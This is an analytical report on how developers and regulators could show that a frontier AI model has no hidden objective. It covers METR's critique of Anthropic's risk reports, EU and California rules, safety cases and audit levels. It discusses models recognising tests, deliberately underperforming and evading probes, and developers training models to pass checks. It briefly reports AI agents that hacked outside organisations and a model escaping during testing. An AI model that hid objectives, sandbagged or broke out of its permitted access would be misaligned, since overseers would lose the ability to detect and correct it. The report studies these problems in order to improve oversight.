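METR nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is the most serious criticism, because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

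METR (2026) had raised some of the same problems in March, when it reviewed an earlier report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it reveals only the misbehaviour that someone notices, and it provides no evidence about a model that the company hasn't released.

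Anthropic acknowledged these weaknesses in its report. Among the limitations, it listed that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, may have stronger covert abilities, and may be misaligned in particular situations that are hard to find. It also warned that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic and METR disagree more about how much the evidence proves than about the level of risk. As Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so neither could appeal to an accepted standard.

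### Where behavioural testing is adequate

Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases that use behavioural testing for some purposes. They consider it sufficient for showing that a model has an ability, and often adequate for measuring demographic bias, resistance to specified kinds of disturbance, and the limits of narrow skills.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot gives worse loan advice to customers with foreign-sounding names. Testers can take several thousand real questions from the bank's records, change only the name and compare the answers. The bank cares about the answers, so it doesn't need to know the model's goals. Using real questions makes the test resemble real use, and the bank can estimate how large a difference the test might have missed. A model could in theory recognise this test too, but the bank can reduce that risk by checking a sample of real conversations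 afterwards.

A narrow claim of inability can also be reasonable if the testers try hard enough. If specialists retrain a small model on good examples of a task, give it suitable tools and still can't get it to succeed, the developer has fair grounds for saying the model can't do the task. The claim would apply to that version of the model with those tools, and the developer would have to repeat the work after a significant update to either.

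## Evidence rules for AI developers in law and in proposals

Anthropic and METR had no legal standard to appeal to when they disagreed about how much Anthropic's evidence proved. The European Union and California both require developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, but neither seems to set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of cases for the tests. Researchers have proposed stricter rules. The claim that a model has no hidden objective, which no developer can yet prove, would be a hard test case for those rules.

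### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. Developers can sign the code or comply in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

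According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code gives particular attention to four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. A hidden objective fits best under loss of control. Signatories must also describe how they intend each model to behave, and an auditor can compare the model's objectives with that description. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* lists the description's contents.

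The code's standard of evidence is demanding, but it is relative to the best methods available. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least "state-of-the-art" methods to bring out a model's full abilities and to limit deception by the model during tests. Testers have to match what a real attacker could do, for example by retraining the model or giving it tools. METR (2025) has published framework text, partly derived from the code, that also requires reproducibility, external validity and internal validity, meaning that a study's own design supports its conclusion. But the best available method may still be poor, so a developer could use the best existing lie-detection probe and miss many lies.

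Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions, one for models that have already proved comparably safe and one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's activations and a version with few safeguards.

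The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, including extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models.

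The EU AI Act's first hard case concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Brando Benifei, who handled the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one break-in from a company blog post (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The AI Office had apparently not fined any developer by early December.

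### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework and transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Seth and Sankarapu give the deadline as 15 days.

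The law leaves most of the standard of evidence to the developer, because the developer writes the framework. A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a statement the law forbids, or breaks its own framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The penalty can reach $1 million, according to BillTrack50, and the state's Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A developer that promises only "appropriate testing" therefore takes less legal risk than one that promises a measured error rate.

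*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach, arguing that strict rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but the report acknowledges that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The law also did not cover OpenAI's break-in, which its sponsor, Scott Wiener, says was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

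California has since adopted laws that the governor's office calls the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### Voluntary guidance on validity

The clearest official guidance on validity comes from a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its MEASURE 2.5 section concerns showing that a system is valid and reliable before deployment. Mukundan and colleagues report that the accompanying playbook distinguishes construct, internal and external validity, and discusses the danger of using stand-ins for qualities such as honesty. It recommends that organisations write down their assumptions, consult experts in the field and respond when someone uses a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. Nobody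 checks whether companies follow this advice or penalises them for ignoring it.

### A survey of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, standards, voluntary codes and similar documents from around the world. For each, they noted the explicit requirements, the assumptions about the model, the evidence accepted, and how much access a checker would need. They then compared the access needed with what outside evaluators routinely have, which is mostly access to a model's behaviour. They marked the result green if outsiders can check the claims now, amber if they could with better access arrangements, and red if they would need access nobody provides at scale.

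They rated 16 of the 21 amber and three, including SB 53, red. They rated Singapore's AI Verify scheme partly green because it mostly tests specific properties, such as bias and robustness. They did not rate a United Nations resolution.

The colour ratings are less objective than they look. SB 53 accepts tests and documents as evidence, and outsiders can examine both. Seth and Sankarapu still rated it red because they read the law as implying that a meaningful risk assessment would have to show, among other things, that the model has no hidden objectives. They accept that the ratings involve such judgments, and that lawmakers may have chosen to regulate a developer's procedures because nobody could verify the outcome.

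Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original texts, and they made some errors. They say that SB 53, one of those four, has no civil penalties, but it does. They also list the EU code as requiring only behavioural access, although it mentions access to activations. Their main conclusion probably still holds, because even an evaluator with full access has no method that can rule out a hidden objective.

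### Safety cases

The best-known proposal is to require a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965. The writer usually starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence, so readers can see where the argument is weak. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety policies.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Most AI safety cases defend the release of a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because engineers reduced the dangers throughout its design, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. One published AI example claimed that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cited evidence, but gave no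 argument for why the evidence supported the claim. Feakins and colleagues fear "paper safety", in which a developer writes the safety case to justify a decision it has already made.

They want developers to list possible hazards at the start, reduce each one and record the risk that remains. A named person or body must then accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators let a company stop adding precautions when the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule helps with catastrophic risks. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, even a tiny chance of human extinction looks intolerable, so without the rule a developer could never release anything. But the rule works only if someone can estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk.

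To claim that its model had no hidden objective, a developer would have to explain what it did during training to prevent one, how it looked for one before release, and how it would detect and contain one afterwards. The claim would be only one part of a larger argument that the system will not cause a catastrophe. This is an advantage because the developer could also rely on controls that limit the damage if the claim is wrong.

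The comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Seth and Sankarapu point out that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what can happen. AI developers don't know which training decisions produce hidden objectives. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI industry lacks the standards from which other industries derive specific safety requirements. Without such standards, a developer could complete every part of the argument with weak evidence.

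### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", in which an institution states exactly what it is claiming and may rely on the claim only as far as the evidence supports it. They wrote it for claims about people, such as job applicants, but its questions also suit claims about models:

| Question | What a developer would have to explain about "no hidden objective" |
|---|---|
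| What is the claim? | Which objectives count, in which version of the model, and what decision depends on the answer |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Why a clean result shows that the objective is absent, and not just that the model is unaware of it |
| What could undermine the inference? | Whether a model that recognised the tests would have passed them anyway |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Whether the tests covered the users, tools and tasks the model will meet |
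| What reliance is justified? | Which uses the evidence supports, and which need more |
| Who must answer a challenge? | Who is responsible, and who can examine the evidence and overturn the decision |
| When must reliance change? | Which updates or incidents require new tests, and who can suspend the model |

The question about what could undermine the inference is the hardest, for a reason that Mukundan and colleagues express in one line of mathematics. Let o be everything the testers observe and z be the hidden fact, here whether the model has a hidden objective. Then:

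p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The test results let the developer estimate p(o), how often each pattern of results occurs, but they don't determine q(z | o), the probability of a hidden objective given those results. One auditor may put that probability at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both fit the results equally well. More tests of the same kind improve only the estimate of p(o). To settle the disagreement, the developer needs a different kind of evidence or a well-supported assumption, for example that a model this weak could not hide an objective through thousands of tests.

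An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the developer must reword or withdraw it. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use is allowed, with monitoring and enforceable restrictions. If the evidence is insufficient, or if it contradicts the claim, the developer must limit or suspend its reliance on the claim.

No developer today could get an assessor to accept the full claim about hidden objectives. A developer might get approval for a narrower claim, such as "our searches found no hidden objective in this version when it dealt with business customers", and permission to use the model for programming tasks under a separate monitor.

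Mukundan and colleagues set no general accuracy threshold, because the evidence needed depends on the claim and the harm a mistake would do. That is reasonable, but two assessors could reach different findings on the same evidence, and nobody has yet tested how often this would happen.

### Assurance levels for outside audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to verify developers' safety claims and to state how much confidence each audit deserves. They propose four levels:

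| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an ordinary interface, and some documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, the developer's safety case, incident records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples examined, and sophisticated fraud |
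| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything in level 3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 would not be practical before 2027, even with heavy investment. Practice is far from level 2. In its October review of Anthropic's low-risk claim, for example, METR worked only from the company's report, whereas a level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests.

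At level 1, an auditor could report only that a few weeks of testing had found no sign of a hidden objective. At level 2, the auditor would also use the model's internals to investigate whether it was deliberately underperforming, and check that the audited model was the one the public was using. Level 3 would add thorough interpretability research on all the company's models.

But the levels mainly measure how far the auditor has to trust the company. A level 4 auditor might be nearly certain that the company had concealed nothing and still not know whether its model was deceptive.

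### A pilot for internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu try to deal with the model itself. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer gives an outside verifier evidence from inside the model, on six terms:

- The claim must have the form "the model reliably does X in setting Y", and the verifier must be able to test it on cases the verifier controls.
- The developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.
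- An independent party sets minimum results in advance. The probe must score at least 0.95 on the accuracy index. Disabling the components identified by patching must change the behaviour by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and safety training must have strengthened the internal pattern.
- The verifier repeats the work in a sealed computing environment, so that the model's weights stay secret.
- Both sides agree on a limit to computing time, such as one day on a single advanced chip.
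- The verifier publishes the outcome, even if the attempt fails.

The claim "this model has no hidden objective" would not qualify, because the verifier can't test it on a set of cases. The developer would have to choose a narrower claim, such as "the model reliably reports its instructions when a business customer asks about them". In the pilot, the verifier could check that claim in more depth than a behavioural test allows, but couldn't verify the kind of claim that led Seth and Sankarapu to propose the pilot. They accept that regulators may have to ask for narrower claims if internal evidence proves unreliable.

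The minimum score for the probe is also too weak. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* would have passed, although it missed most deceptive cases at a strict threshold. A better rule would require the probe to catch a minimum share of lies at a stated false positive rate.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that a probe or patching result can be reproducible without revealing what drives the model's behaviour. They reply that three different methods are less likely to mislead in the same way. This is plausible, but the third method requires the model as it was before safety training, which companies may not want to share. Full patching of the largest models also isn't yet practical in a sealed environment, so the pilot could begin with much smaller models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

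### Objections to stricter evidence rules

Any test written into law may soon be out of date. SWE-bench Verified was abandoned within about two years of its release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so regulation should start with mandatory transparency. A law could avoid part of the problem by requiring a measured error rate on suitable cases without naming them, as the draft of Rule 707 does when it asks for validation studies.

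Brundage and colleagues would also make approvals lapse. Each certificate would specify the model version, its safeguards and how people could use it, and a significant change to any of these would trigger a new review. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a significant change. If the threshold is too low, auditors would constantly be reviewing minor updates, but if it is too high, a dangerous change could go unreviewed.

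A second worry is that strict rules would exclude weak but useful evidence. In the earlier example, one clean result from a weak probe cut an auditor's estimate of the chance of a hidden objective only from 10% to about 7%. But three clean results would cut it to about 3.6% if the probes made independent mistakes. A rule that rejected each probe because it was weak on its own would lose that information.

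The proposals mostly avoid this mistake. A Validity Case lets a developer support a modest claim with weak evidence, and a safety case can combine several weak pieces of evidence. The developer would still have to show that their errors are independent, because otherwise the chance could stay at about 7%.

Regulators may also lack the staff to judge the evidence. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Putting the burden of proof on developers would help, because the regulator could then review studies instead of running them. Private auditors could do much of the checking, but an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would therefore ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and create a public-interest body to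 supervise auditors. They also want research on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers would train their models to pass the tests. Seth and Sankarapu admit that a developer could train a model to produce the internal pattern a probe looks for, even if that pattern had little to do with how the model behaved in use. Auditors can make this harder by keeping their test cases secret and testing where the developer can't watch.

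Secrecy doesn't stop a developer from taking a test repeatedly. If each unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits ten has about a 65% chance that at least one passes. Publishing every result, as Seth and Sankarapu propose, would let readers see the failed attempts as well as any that passed. It would not reveal versions that the developer had tested privately and discarded, so an auditor would also need the company's training and testing records.
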